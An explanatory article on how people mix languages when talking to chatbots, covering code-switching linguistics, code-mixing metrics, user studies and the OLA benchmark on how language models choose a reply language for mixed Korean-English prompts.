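# How AI models should reason and reply when users mix languages

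## What does it mean to mix languages, and what does a model see when someone does?

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation. It is common wherever many people speak more than one language, and people who do it with friends also do it with chatbots. In turn-by-turn switching, the language changes from one message to the next, as when a user asks "What time is it in Lagos?" and follows up with "¿Y en Tokio?" In within-message mixing, a single message contains more than one language. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) gives the example "kal me movie dekhne ja raha hu. How are the reviews?" The first sentence is Hindi for "I'm going to see a movie tomorrow", with the English noun "movie", and the second is English. Many computer scientists call this second form code-mixing, though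 some authors use that term as a synonym for code-switching.

Linguists did not always consider switching between languages normal. Nilep (2006), in *“Code Switching” in Sociocultural Linguistics*, recounts that Uriel Weinreich, an influential early writer on language contact, thought an ideal bilingual would keep the two languages for separate occasions. In 1953 Weinreich attributed frequent switching to hearing the same adults use both languages indiscriminately in childhood. A year later Hans Vogt treated switching as natural and common, and the field now largely agrees. People switch to quote someone, to get a listener's attention, or to soften or sharpen a remark by repeating it in the other language. Czech-English bilinguals speaking Czech tend to switch to English for the words that carry the most information, according to research that Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues (2023) review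 in *A Survey of Code-switching*.

The best-known account of what a switch does socially comes from Jan-Petter Blom and John Gumperz, who studied Hemnesberget, a settlement of about 1,300 people in northern Norway. Most residents commanded both standard Bokmål and the local dialect, Ranamål. In a 1972 paper Blom and Gumperz separated two uses of the pair:

- **Situational switching** marks a change in the situation itself. Teachers reported that they lectured in Bokmål and moved to Ranamål when they wanted open debate. The people and the room stayed the same, but a lecture had become a discussion.
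- **Metaphorical switching** leaves the situation alone and adds a shade of meaning. Clerks and residents at the community office did their business in Bokmål, and a local phrase dropped into that talk could lend it a note of confidentiality.

As Nilep notes, critics have complained that the 1972 paper contains very little actual talk, and that "local" and "standard" in rural Norway are more norms in people's heads than two cleanly separable codes. The paper's distinction still helps with chatbots. A user who chats in English and then sets out a tax problem in Spanish may have changed the terms of the conversation, while one who adds "por favor" to an English request almost certainly hasn't. The model has little besides the text to judge which has happened.

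### Frames, insertions and loanwords

The two languages in a mixed sentence usually have unequal roles. In Carol Myers-Scotton's Matrix Language Frame model, which most computational work relies on, the matrix language supplies the grammar, and the embedded language supplies words or phrases that fit into it. In the movie example, Hindi is the matrix language because the verb comes at the end, as Hindi requires, and English is the embedded language.

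The model applies clause by clause. Doğruöz and colleagues cite an English-Afrikaans sentence, "I love Horlicks maar hierś niks" ("but there's nothing there"), where each clause keeps its own language and neither is embedded in the other. They also report that linguists contest the model, partly because the criteria for identifying the matrix language are ambiguous. Barbara Bullock and colleagues showed in 2018 that different ways of identifying it agree reliably only on sentences with simple insertions. Software still needs a rule, and a common one is to choose the language with the most words. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a study of how models mix languages while reasoning, uses this rule.

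A foreign-looking word may be a loanword rather than a switch. A loanword belongs to the language that has adopted it, so a German who asks for "Feedback" is speaking German and need not know any English. A nonce borrowing, the one-off use of a single foreign word under the host language's grammar, falls between an established loanword and a true switch. Doğruöz and colleagues contrast "This is a good baile!", which requires knowing one word of Spanish (*baile*, a dance party), with a bilingual child's "Echte Name-si Christa" ("her real name is Christa"), which requires knowing how both grammars work because it puts a Turkish possessive ending on a German noun.

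Grammar is therefore the usual test for telling a borrowing from a switch. Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos (2026), in *Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing*, apply it to recordings of Spanish-English bilinguals in New Mexico. In "con la flashlight en una mano" the English noun takes a Spanish feminine article, and in "unos desks muy grandes" the adjective follows the noun, as is usual in Spanish. Both nouns count as single-word borrowings. "Y para nosotros it was a snap" contains a switch, because the English part is several words long and follows English grammar. Counting borrowings as switches makes switching look more lopsided. Within sentences, 53% of multi-word switches went from Spanish into English and 47% went the other way, but with single words included the split was 60 to 40.

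Names are an easier case. Srivastava and Singh point out that "Tendulkar scored more centuries than Kohli in Delhi" is an English sentence, even though it contains Indian names.

### Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters

Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. Yet people very often type both in Latin letters, as in the movie example. Writing a language in another script is called transliteration. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) say people do this mainly because it makes typing easier. A writer who frequently mixes in English words would otherwise have to keep switching keyboards. People who mix English into Chinese, Japanese or Korean, however, typically keep the original script.

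Hindi written in Latin letters has no standard spelling. In the ten collections of Hindi-English text that Srivastava and Singh examined, the word for "not" appears as *nahi*, *nhi*, *nai*, *nae* and *ni*. The script can also mislead people about whether a text is mixed. Srivastava and Singh asked three people fluent in both languages to rate sentences from 0 (one language only) to 10 (heavily mixed). One sentence was entirely Hindi, in Latin letters. Two raters gave it 0 and 1, and the third gave it 9.

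### What reaches the model

Before a language model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, and passes them to the model as a sequence of numbers. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer word or an unusual spelling is split into several. Nothing in the sequence marks a token as Hindi or English, so anything the model infers about language comes from the surrounding tokens and from patterns in its training text.

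Spelling alone can leave a word's language and meaning unclear. In the movie example, "me" is the Hindi for "I". In another of Srivastava and Singh's examples, "4 din me 2 accidents, kuch to jhol hai" ("two accidents in four days, something's fishy"), "me" means "in", and "to" is a Hindi particle of emphasis. Both are also common English words. A reader who knows both languages works out the right meaning without noticing the ambiguity.

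A separate program or human annotators add the language labels in research papers after the text is written, and these labels contain errors. Lin and Jurgens tested their word labeler on 140 held-out texts and found that it labeled 93.3% of words correctly. Srivastava and Singh ran five off-the-shelf language identifiers on Hindi-English text, and the programs' tags differed from each other and from the human annotators' tags.

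Many current models are reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, to work towards an answer before writing the reply. Users often see only the reply, or the reply and a summary of the trace. One exchange can therefore involve three different languages: the prompt language, in which the user wrote; the reasoning language, which is the main language of the trace; and the reply language.

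In practice, models sometimes reason in a different language from the prompt or the reply. When Winata and colleagues gave reasoning models mixed-language questions, the traces were consistently in English, even when most of the question was not. Lin and Jurgens found more variety in traces from 15 models given single-language prompts. For most prompt languages other than English, the models reasoned mainly in English, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts, the traces were often largely in Chinese. This is an example of language drift, in which a trace moves, unasked, into a language other than the prompt's. A model can therefore answer a Hindi question in Hindi after reasoning largely in Chinese, and someone who reads only the answer would not know.

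### Measuring how mixed a sentence is

Researchers describe mixed text with two common measures. The switch-point fraction is the share of boundaries between neighboring words at which the language changes. With N words and P switches,

switch-point fraction = P / (N − 1).

The code-mixing index, in its simple form, is the share of words that are not in the sentence's most frequent language:

code-mixing index = (N − words in the most frequent language) / N.

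Names, hashtags and other words that belong to no particular language drop out of the count, and some authors multiply the result by 100.

The message "Kal meeting hai, can you draft ek short email boss ko?" ("There's a meeting tomorrow, can you draft a short email to the boss?") has 11 words, of which four are Hindi (*kal*, *hai*, *ek*, *ko*) and seven are English. The language changes before and after "meeting", between *hai* and "can", before and after *ek*, and before *ko*. That makes 6 switches over 10 word boundaries, so the switch-point fraction is 0.6. The simple code-mixing index is 4/11, or 0.36.

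But the index exists in more than one version, and published values are comparable only when they use the same formula. Winata and colleagues add the number of switches to the top of the fraction, which gives (4 + 6)/11, or 0.91, for the same sentence. Srivastava and Singh describe an intermediate version, a weighted average of the simple index and the number of switches per word, which comes to 0.45 with equal weights. With two languages, the simple form can never pass 0.5, because one language always has at least half the words, while the version with added switches can go above 1. One of the Hindi-English collections that Srivastava and Singh list has a reported index of 75.76 out of 100, which the simple form cannot produce from two languages.

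The labels matter as much as the formula. "Meeting" and "boss" are everyday words in Indian offices, and an annotator could reasonably treat both as loanwords in Hindi. The table shows the calculation with the two words labeled as English and as Hindi.

| | "Meeting" and "boss" as English | "Meeting" and "boss" as Hindi loanwords |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English words / Hindi words | 7 / 4 | 5 / 6 |
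| Switches (10 boundaries) | 6 | 4 |
| Switch-point fraction | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Code-mixing index, simple form | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Code-mixing index, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Code-mixing index, Winata and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Language with the most words | English | Hindi |

Relabeling two words makes the sentence more mixed by the simple index and less mixed by every other measure in the table. It also flips the majority language, and so the matrix language if one identifies it by counting words. Neither count gets the grammar right, because the matrix language changes at the comma and becomes unclear near the end. "Kal meeting hai" is a Hindi clause with its verb at the end, whether "meeting" is labeled Hindi or English. "Can you draft ek short email" has an English frame, but "boss ko" returns to Hindi order, with the word for "to" after the noun.

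The sentence also switches languages much more often than people do in real speech. Lin and Jurgens point out that the switch-point fraction is mathematically the same as the I-Index, which Pattichis and colleagues computed for ten of the New Mexico recordings. The values ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 for multi-word switches, even though switching is a normal way to talk in that community. Switches also tend to fall at breaks in intonation, such as the end of a sentence or a change of speaker. In the full set of recordings, 88% of 9,375 switches fell at such a break, and only 12% fell inside a single run of speech. In the office message, probably only the switch at the comma falls at a break like that.

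Test material for models also tends to switch languages often. Winata and colleagues had a model generate Spanish-English questions, which average between 0.26 and 0.42 on the switch-point fraction, depending on the method. These scores differ from those for recorded talk partly because every test question was meant to be mixed, whereas an hour of talk includes long stretches in one language.

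## How do people mix languages with chatbots, and what do they want back?

Most people in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands with ties to the Netherlands, use four languages in daily life: Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole (Papiamentu in Curaçao, Papiamento in Aruba). English and Spanish are among the best-supported languages in software, but the Creole has perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 speakers and two spelling systems, and the major translation systems added it only in 2022 and 2024. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed which of the four languages students there choose when they talk to a chatbot.

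The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses before collecting data. Forty-two university students each held two five-minute typed chats, the first about their studies and careers and the second about local food and customs. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 18 students and on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick for the other 24. It always opened in English. The researchers told students they could answer in any language and switch as they normally would, and instructed the bot to reply entirely in the language of the latest message.

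English was the main language in both chats, but students used the other languages more when the topic turned to food and culture. The table gives the average share of a student's messages.

| | University chat | Food and culture chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch or English, all students | 78.1% | 67.4% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, all students | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, GPT-5.5 group | 2.8% | 22.4% |
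| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, Llama group | 23.9% | 24.5% |

The researchers had predicted this rise, from 15% to 24%, because the islands' universities teach in Dutch and English while Papiamentu/o is the main language at home. But after correction for multiple tests, the shift was statistically significant only in the GPT-5.5 group. This doesn't show that the model caused the shift, because students weren't randomly assigned to a model and used whichever was running at their session. The two groups reached about the same level in the second chat, but the GPT-5.5 group started lower, hardly using Papiamentu/o or Spanish in the first. Everyone also talked about university first, so some students may have used more Papiamentu/o later because they had already seen the bot switch languages to match theirs.

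In a comparison group of 20 international students in Curaçao, whose medical school teaches only in English, the share of messages in English also fell, from 99% to 87%. Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish were among the languages that replaced it.

Few students switched languages often. The median was 0 to 1.5 turn-by-turn switches per chat, depending on the group and topic. Students mixed languages within a message even less often, in 13 of 479 messages (1.6% to 3.2% across groups and topics). The messages averaged only 6 to 11 words, which leaves little room for mixing.

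Between 89% and 97% of switches came right after the bot asked a new question, but this means little because the researchers' prompt made the bot end every turn with a question. In one exception, a student wrote in Papiamentu, the bot answered in Spanish, and the student replied in English, "Speak Papiamentu!"

In the survey, 83.3% of students named Papiamentu/o as the language they mainly use with friends, and 59.5% named Dutch for university. For AI, 66.7% named English, which led in no other setting. Yet students did not report being less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person. The statement that they felt more comfortable doing so with a chatbot averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale, statistically indistinguishable from the neutral 3. This is weak evidence either way, because the survey also included the reverse statement and answers to the two were almost unrelated,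 even though anyone who agrees with one should disagree with the other.

The English opening message probably pushed students towards English, and Bush and colleagues say the most important follow-up is to vary it. The chats were also short, the students knew they were in a study, and 22 of the 64 people who started did not finish.

### Do people want a bot that mixes too?

The bot in the Caribbean study used only one language per reply. Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, tested whether 91 participants from India would prefer a bot that mixed Hindi and English. Software of the time mixed languages badly, so trained linguists sat between the user and Mitsuku, an English-language chatbot, and rewrote its replies.

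Every participant first chatted with a version that replied in English. Half then used a version that mixed Hindi and English in every reply. The other half used a "nudging" version, which began in English, added a little Hindi, and used more only if the user also mixed in Hindi. If the user stayed in English, it cut back on Hindi.

Participants rated the mixing versions higher than the English one on seven-point scales, by 5.28 to 4.46 for conversational skill and by 5.24 to 4.39 for human-likeness. About half (53%) said mixing had improved their opinion of the bot, and 13% said it had worsened it, with complaints of informality, awkward sentences and too much mixing. Among participants who mixed languages themselves, constant mixing scored slightly higher than nudging for human-likeness (5.5 against 5.38), but opinions of it varied more. Bawa and colleagues therefore recommend nudging when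 a designer doesn't know the user's tastes. This advice is sensible, though the difference behind it is tiny. The larger gap between mixing and English is also less certain than it looks, because everyone used the English version first and some of the gain could be novelty.

In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025), Spanish-English bilinguals living in the United States played the Map Task with GPT-4. In this game, one player describes a route on a map and the other reproduces it from the description alone. The participants took turns in both roles and rated the experience from 0 to 100.

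In the first experiment, with 218 people, the researchers changed the language of whole messages. Different groups got a bot that

- wrote whatever GPT-4 produced, unaltered;
- matched the language of the player's last message;
- always answered in the *other* language;
- changed language after three messages in the same one; or
- switched language at random half the time.

Only the random bot did significantly worse than the unaltered one, scoring 70.0 against 83.6 for enjoyment and 43.5 against 29.8 for difficulty communicating. The researchers had expected people to dislike the bot that always answered in the other language, but it scored about as well as the rest. They guess that it seemed polite because when a player switched to Spanish for the bot's sake, the bot switched to English in return.

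The second experiment, with 171 people, tested grammar. In Spanish, "fork" is masculine (*el tenedor*) and "spoon" is feminine (*la cuchara*). When bilinguals put an English noun into a Spanish sentence, they often use the masculine *el* regardless, so both "el fork" and "el spoon" sound normal. "La spoon" is uncommon, and bilinguals almost never say "la fork". The researchers had the bot speak Spanish and swapped in English nouns according to different rules. Asterisks mark significant differences from the first row.

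| Bot's noun phrases | Enjoyment | Difficulty communicating | Route error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Spanish | 86.0 | 37.3 | 3.1 |
| English nouns with the Spanish gender ("el fork", "la spoon") | 77.9* | 42.3 | 3.6 |
| Feminine nouns only, with masculine articles ("el spoon") | 84.1 | 31.7 | 2.2* |
| Masculine nouns only, with feminine articles ("la fork") | 74.7* | 48.6* | 3.1 |

People clearly disliked the ungrammatical "la fork" version, and it took them more effort. Geckt and colleagues also write that it made people less successful at the task, but the routes were as accurate as with the all-Spanish bot. Routes were more accurate with the natural "el spoon" version. The second row is a little surprising because people enjoyed that version less even though most of its mixing is acceptable. It replaced every noun it could, about twice as many as the other two mixing versions, so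 the amount of mixing may have annoyed people.

Players in the two map experiments did not enjoy any of the mixing versions more than the unaltered bot, whereas the Indian participants clearly preferred mixing. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The Indian study involved casual chat, and linguists wrote the mixed replies. The map players had a task to finish, most of them were stronger in English than in Spanish, and in the second experiment the mixing came from a dictionary. Some people seem to welcome mixing by a bot in casual conversation if it resembles what bilinguals actually say, but these studies are not enough to conclude that multilingual users in general want it.

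People who mix languages may care more about a chatbot understanding them than about it mixing languages itself. Bush and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yunjae Choi, Minha Lee and Sangsu Lee whose participants had this preference and also wanted to know which languages the agent could handle.

### How much people mix depends on the bot

Parekh, Ahn and colleagues had people play a Hindi-English game with a bot (*Understanding Linguistic Accommodation in Code-Switched Human-Machine Dialogues*, 2020). The person and the bot each had a list of friends, and they asked each other questions until they found the friend they shared. People mixed languages significantly more when the bot did than when it used one language.

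The Map Task players adapted too. In the second experiment, they produced 17 mixed phrases like "el fork" with the all-Spanish bot, 110 with the "el spoon" bot, and 58 with the "la fork" bot. The "la fork" bot's clumsy mixing may have discouraged players from mixing, but these are totals, so a few players who mixed a lot could account for much of the difference.

People also seem to mix languages more when they know the bot understands both. In *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025), Park, Han and colleagues recorded 39 Korean students practicing spoken English with GPT-4o over six weeks. For 19 of them, the bot posed as a partner who understood only English. For the other 20, it opened by saying it could speak both English and Korean. The researchers also told this version to respond to Korean expressions, for instance by asking about them or offering an English equivalent, so its English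 replies sometimes contained Korean words. Students with the English-only partner used Korean in 3.4% of their utterances, compared with 12.0% for the others. The bot's announcement and its own use of Korean may both have contributed to the difference.

The table compares rates of language mixing within messages across these studies. It includes the Spanish-English friend game that Ahn, Jimenez and colleagues (2020) ran. For both friend games, the figures cover only the versions in which players did best.

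| Study | Setting | Mixed messages or utterances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bush and colleagues | Four languages; bot uses one per reply | 1.6–3.2% |
| Park and colleagues | English practice; bot poses as English-only | 3.4% |
| Park and colleagues | English practice; bot says it knows Korean | 12.0% |
| Geckt and colleagues | Spanish-English map game | 10–11% |
| Ahn and colleagues | Spanish-English friend game | 37–44% |
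| Parekh and colleagues | Hindi-English friend game | 46–53% |

Hindi-English speakers mix readily. In the Indian study, 64 of the 91 people did so at some point with the mixing bots. But the last row doesn't prove that they mix far more than anyone else, because the friend games encouraged mixing. The Spanish-English instructions told players to use "English, Spanish, or a mixture of the two", under a title that translates as "Let's chat in Spanglish!" The map game's instructions didn't mention mixing, and the Spanish-English rate there was about a quarter as high. This difference in instructions could also explain much of the gap between the Indian and Caribbean figures.

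Fewer than 6% of utterances in a collection of recorded Spanish-English conversations from Miami contain a switch within the sentence, so 10% with a chatbot is not low by comparison.

Simulated users can't replace these measurements. Park and colleagues asked two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to play the Korean learners. The simulated learners mixed languages in 76% and 73% of their turns, while the real learners did so in 7%. Giving the models the real learners' reasons for switching languages, with examples, barely changed the rates.

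### Why logs understate demand

People using the English-only practice partner spoke Korean in about 3% of utterances, while the group that knew the bot understood Korean mixed languages more than three times as often. A company that had only the English-only logs might reasonably conclude that mixed speech wasn't worth supporting.

The kind of mixing also differed. With the English-only partner, 78% of switches were cultural references, such as the names of dishes and holidays, compared with 44% in the two groups together. Students apparently kept the Korean words that were hardest to replace and avoided many of the others. The comparison is imperfect because students with the Korean-aware partner could also press a button to mark a change of language, which may have encouraged them to switch. The students were also there to practice English, so they had a reason to avoid Korean that most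 chatbot users don't have.

Other evidence supports this. Choi and colleagues' participants avoided languages they didn't expect an agent to handle, and they changed how they spoke after it failed. In the Caribbean study, a regression on only 35 people showed that students who rated themselves as more familiar with AI switched less. They may have learned from experience that English works best. One of the Indian participants wrote only in English until the nudging bot used the word "Sacchi?" ("Really?"). The participant replied, "Oh you speak Hindi? Sahi hai!" ("Great!").

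People had good reason to expect little from voice assistants when mixing languages. *Bilingual by Default* (Cihan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the assistants as still monolingual by default. Amazon offers a mixed Hindi-English mode for Alexa in India, but the user has to turn it on.

If a system handles a language badly, people stop using that language with it, and the developer then sees little demand for improvement. A low-resource language like Papiamentu/o is especially vulnerable to this because the chatbot is weakest in it and people use the language for topics close to home.

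Some of the preference for English is probably real, however. A student who studies in English may find it easier to discuss coursework that way, and the Caribbean survey showed no clear sign of discomfort. The bias can also go the other way, since a bot that constantly mixes languages may lead users to mix more than they would have chosen to. Logs only record what people do with one particular bot, so to find out what they would do with a better one, researchers have to change the bot, for instance by randomly varying the language of its first message.

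When users speak to a chatbot, their mixing can disappear from the log even if they don't hold back. Park and colleagues tested 11 transcription systems on the learners' mixed utterances. The best had an error rate of 20.5%, compared with about 4% on plain English or plain Korean. On the switched words alone, every system had an error rate of at least 57.8%. One learner told the bot about eating cold noodles with *gyeoja* (mustard), and it replied about *gyoja* (dumplings). That error still left a Korean word in the transcript, but when software writes a Korean word as an English one, nobody reading the log can tell that the speaker switched.

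## Which language should the model answer in?

Users rarely tell a chatbot which language to reply in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users named a reply language in only 45 of them (13%), often because they wanted a translation. In the rest, the model had to infer which language to use.

Several simple rules could settle the question. Three messages show where they break down:

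- **A pasted text.** A user writes "Summarize this" in English above a long Korean article.
- **A mixed sentence.** A user in India writes "Mera laptop slow hai, battery backup bhi low hai, replace karu ya upgrade?" ("My laptop is slow and the battery life is low too, should I replace it or upgrade?")
- **A switch at turn five.** After four English messages about a lease, the user asks "¿Y si me voy antes?" ("And if I leave early?")

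Most people would probably want the summary in English, the laptop advice in Hindi and the lease answer in Spanish. The table shows what each rule would produce.

| Rule | Pasted Korean text | Hindi-English sentence | Switch to Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the last message | Unclear, since it has two languages | Unclear, since it has two languages | Spanish |
| Follow the majority of words | Korean | English, by 7 words to 6 | Spanish, or English if earlier messages count |
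| Follow the language of the instruction | English | Hindi, going by the grammar | Spanish |
| Keep the session's language | Depends on earlier messages | Depends on earlier messages | English |
| Mirror the mixture | A summary in mixed English and Korean | A Hindi-English mixture | Spanish |
| Ask | A question with an obvious answer | A question that itself needs a language | A question with an obvious answer |

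Answering in the language of the last message works well when each message is in a single language, and the bot in the Caribbean study was given this rule. The rule doesn't settle which language to use when the last message is mixed. It can also fail when the last message isn't mixed. If the user types "Summarize the next message" and then pastes the Korean article separately, a model following the rule will answer in Korean, even though the request was in English.

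Choosing the language with the most words works worse. A long pasted text will always have more words than a short instruction. The laptop sentence has Hindi grammar throughout but one more English word than Hindi, and counting "laptop" as a Hindi loanword would put Hindi ahead.

A model that keeps replying in the language the session began in won't switch because of a stray "gracias". But people often begin in English because they don't expect a chatbot to handle their other language, and under this rule the model would keep replying in English even after they tried that language.

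Asking the user which language to use usually wastes a turn, since they can correct a reply in the wrong language about as quickly as they can answer the question. Asking makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, for example when the model is about to email a client and doesn't know which language the client speaks.

Replying in the language of the instruction works in all three cases, but it fails if the first case changes slightly. Suppose the user pastes a Korean email to a landlord and writes "Make this more polite." The landlord still needs an email in Korean. Any comments on the changes should be in English, so a good reply would contain both languages.

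A better rule is therefore to explain things in the language of the instruction and to edit or continue a text in that text's language. If the instruction mixes languages, the language that supplies its grammar is a better guide than the one that supplies the most words. Earlier messages can help when the grammar is unclear.

### The OLA benchmark

Machine translation researchers noticed wrong-language output well before chatbots became popular, and called it off-target translation. In 2024, Kelly Marchisio and colleagues studied a broader version in language models, which they called language confusion. Oh and colleagues recount that the models sometimes ignored an explicit request such as "Respond in Hindi", or answered in a different language from the prompt. A whole response, a sentence or a single word could be in the wrong language.

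The right language was obvious in those tests. OLA (Output Language Alignment), a benchmark released in January 2026, covers mixed-language prompts, where the model has to infer which language to answer in. It has two parts, both in Korean and English.

The "Simple" part tests mixing within a sentence. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o replace some noun phrases in single-language questions with their equivalents in the other language, keeping the original word order. One resulting question was "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The model is expected to reply in the matrix language, which is English here. This part has 258 prompts with English grammar and 279 with Korean grammar.

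In the "Complex" part, the instruction is in Korean and the text it concerns is in English, or the reverse. The model is expected to answer in the language of the instruction when it summarizes, explains or answers questions about the text, and in the language of the text when it edits or continues the text or does a similar task. This part has 570 prompts with a Korean instruction and 540 with an English one. The instruction comes before the text in half of the prompts and after it in the other half.

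Three native English speakers and three native Korean speakers checked these expectations. They imagined they had written each prompt, chose the language they would expect, and rated how much a reply in the wrong language would bother them. "Critical" meant they would reject the reply and ask again, while "uncomfortable" meant they would accept it but specify the language next time. They gave one of these two ratings to over 90% of the material in both parts.

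The annotators had only a basic command of their second language, so a reply in it could be hard for them to read. Fluent bilinguals might mind less. Oh and colleagues kept prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. That is a lenient threshold, so other bilinguals might accept some of the remaining "wrong" replies.

In a pilot, annotators also disagreed about which reply language they expected for requests such as "Write an essay about...", partly because they were sensitive to whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean. Oh and colleagues turned these requests into questions, which made the benchmark cleaner but removed a common kind of request for which the matrix language may be a poor guide.

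### Models often avoid English

Oh and colleagues tested five models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, LG's EXAONE 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1. A program identified the language of each sentence in a reply, and the reply passed if most sentences were in the expected language. Individual names and technical terms in the other language didn't count as errors.

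The five models passed between 60.9% and 85.8% of the time on the Simple part and between 57.9% and 68.0% on the Complex part. They were close to perfect when the prompt named the reply language, so they could write in the right language but often failed to choose it without that instruction.

Most of the failures came when the answer should have been in English. The researchers also built Simple prompts in Chinese-English and Indonesian-English. The table shows how often each model replied in English to an English sentence containing nouns from another language.

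| Model | Korean nouns | Chinese nouns | Indonesian nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 49.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 54.3% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the Korean figures are up to 3.5 percentage points higher. In the reverse case, with English nouns in a Korean sentence, every model replied in Korean at least 97% of the time. The corresponding figures were at least 74% for Chinese and 89% for Indonesian. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese and Indonesian results are less certain than the Korean ones because the researchers checked the grammar of those prompts but didn't survey people about which language they would expect a reply in.

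The sentences are a little strange. The Korean for "warm-up set" in the example above is just the English phrase spelled in Korean letters. Someone writing in English would have little reason to switch keyboards to type it, so a model might reasonably guess that the writer's main language was Korean. People who put Korean nouns into English sentences probably choose different ones.

This can't excuse all the errors, because the preference for the non-English language also appeared in the Complex part, which is closer to how people use chatbots. OLMo 3.1 chose the expected language for 77.8% of prompts with a Korean instruction and English text, but for only 47.9% of those with an English instruction and Korean text. When English was the right language, the models often failed whether the instruction came before or after the text.

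Oh and colleagues suspect that the mixed-language examples in training data tend to have non-English replies. Their comparison of model versions fits this explanation. Qwen and OLMo models trained on human preferences or example answers favoured Korean more than the base models, which had only learned to predict text. Versions trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers, moved partway back towards English.

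### Why telling the model to think about it doesn't always help

For English sentences with Korean nouns, superficial features of the prompt predicted the reply language. The more Korean letters a prompt contained, the more likely the reply was to be in Korean. The language of the last word also mattered, even when that word was only part of a short inserted phrase, but the language of the first word did not. A model that relies on these cues roughly follows the word-counting rule, with extra weight on the end of the message.

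Most models scored lower on the Simple part, some substantially, when Oh and colleagues told them to decide on a language and briefly explain the choice before answering. On average, more than 92% of the replies were in the language the model had just chosen, so the errors usually came from the choice itself.

They also put the correct rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. There they explained what a matrix language is and when to follow the instruction or the text. The table shows the results for the English sentences containing Korean nouns, with the rule alone and with four worked examples added.

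| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

The rule almost completely fixed Gemini's problem but made three of the other models worse, so developers have to test even a sensible instruction on their own model. Additional training on about 1,000 pairs of good and bad replies also helped OLMo in most settings.

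All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may not describe current models. OLA also contains only single messages, so it provides no evidence on what models do when a user changes language mid-conversation.

### Replies that change language partway through

A reply can start in the right language and then switch to the wrong one. One prompt was an English question about advances in AI, with the words for "artificial intelligence", "healthcare" and "finance" in Korean. GPT-5.1 began with an English sentence, then wrote its first heading and the rest of its reply in Korean. With English-grammar prompts, though, models more often wrote the whole reply in the wrong language, and those that started in the wrong language almost never switched to the right one.

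With Korean-grammar prompts, the models nearly always replied in Korean but sometimes inserted text in a language that appeared nowhere in the conversation. On average, 5.4% of replies had such an intrusion at the sentence level and 2.5% had one at the character level. In an answer about Liberation Day, OLMo 3.1 wrote "colonialism" in a mix of Cyrillic and Korean letters that sounds roughly like the Russian word. Qwen 2.5 ended an answer about the past tense in garbled Chinese.

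The published rates probably miss cases like the second one. The researchers left Chinese out of the count because Korean writers sometimes use Chinese characters legitimately.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make intrusions more common. On the Korean-grammar prompts, 0.24% of the OLMo base model's replies contained characters from an unexpected script, compared with 10.25% for the fully trained version. The rate was also 0.24% for the Qwen base model, and 9.42% for QwQ, a reasoning model from the same family. A reply passes OLA's main test when most of its sentences are in the expected language, so a model can score well while producing text that no Korean reader would consider normal.

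### Should the reply be mixed too?

Mirroring a user's mix of languages has some appeal because the model doesn't have to decide which language the user prefers, and the user keeps familiar words. Someone who knows a technical term only in English may not recognize its Hindi translation. The Indian participants in the earlier chatbot study also rated bots that mixed Hindi and English above one that used only English.

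But linguists wrote those bots' replies, and models may not mix as well. Oh and colleagues found that models answering mixed prompts overused bilingual labels, such as a Korean term followed by its English translation and an abbreviation. The models also repeated inserted phrases from the question more than necessary. One Korean reply spelled the English word "mindfulness" in Korean letters, even though the user had just used the Korean word for it. Bilinguals playing the map game disliked mixing that broke their usual grammatical habits, and they also found an unpredictable bot annoying.

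Even a model that mixes languages fluently could seem patronizing. People mix partly because of whom they are talking to and what they have in common, so a chatbot that immediately copies them may sound as if it is imitating an accent. The proportions of a mixture also often mean very little. A user who inserts an English word because it came to mind first isn't asking for a half-English reply.

Copying the user's mix of languages is also wrong when someone else will read the result. A person who uses both Hindi and English to ask for a cover letter presumably doesn't want the letter to mix them too.

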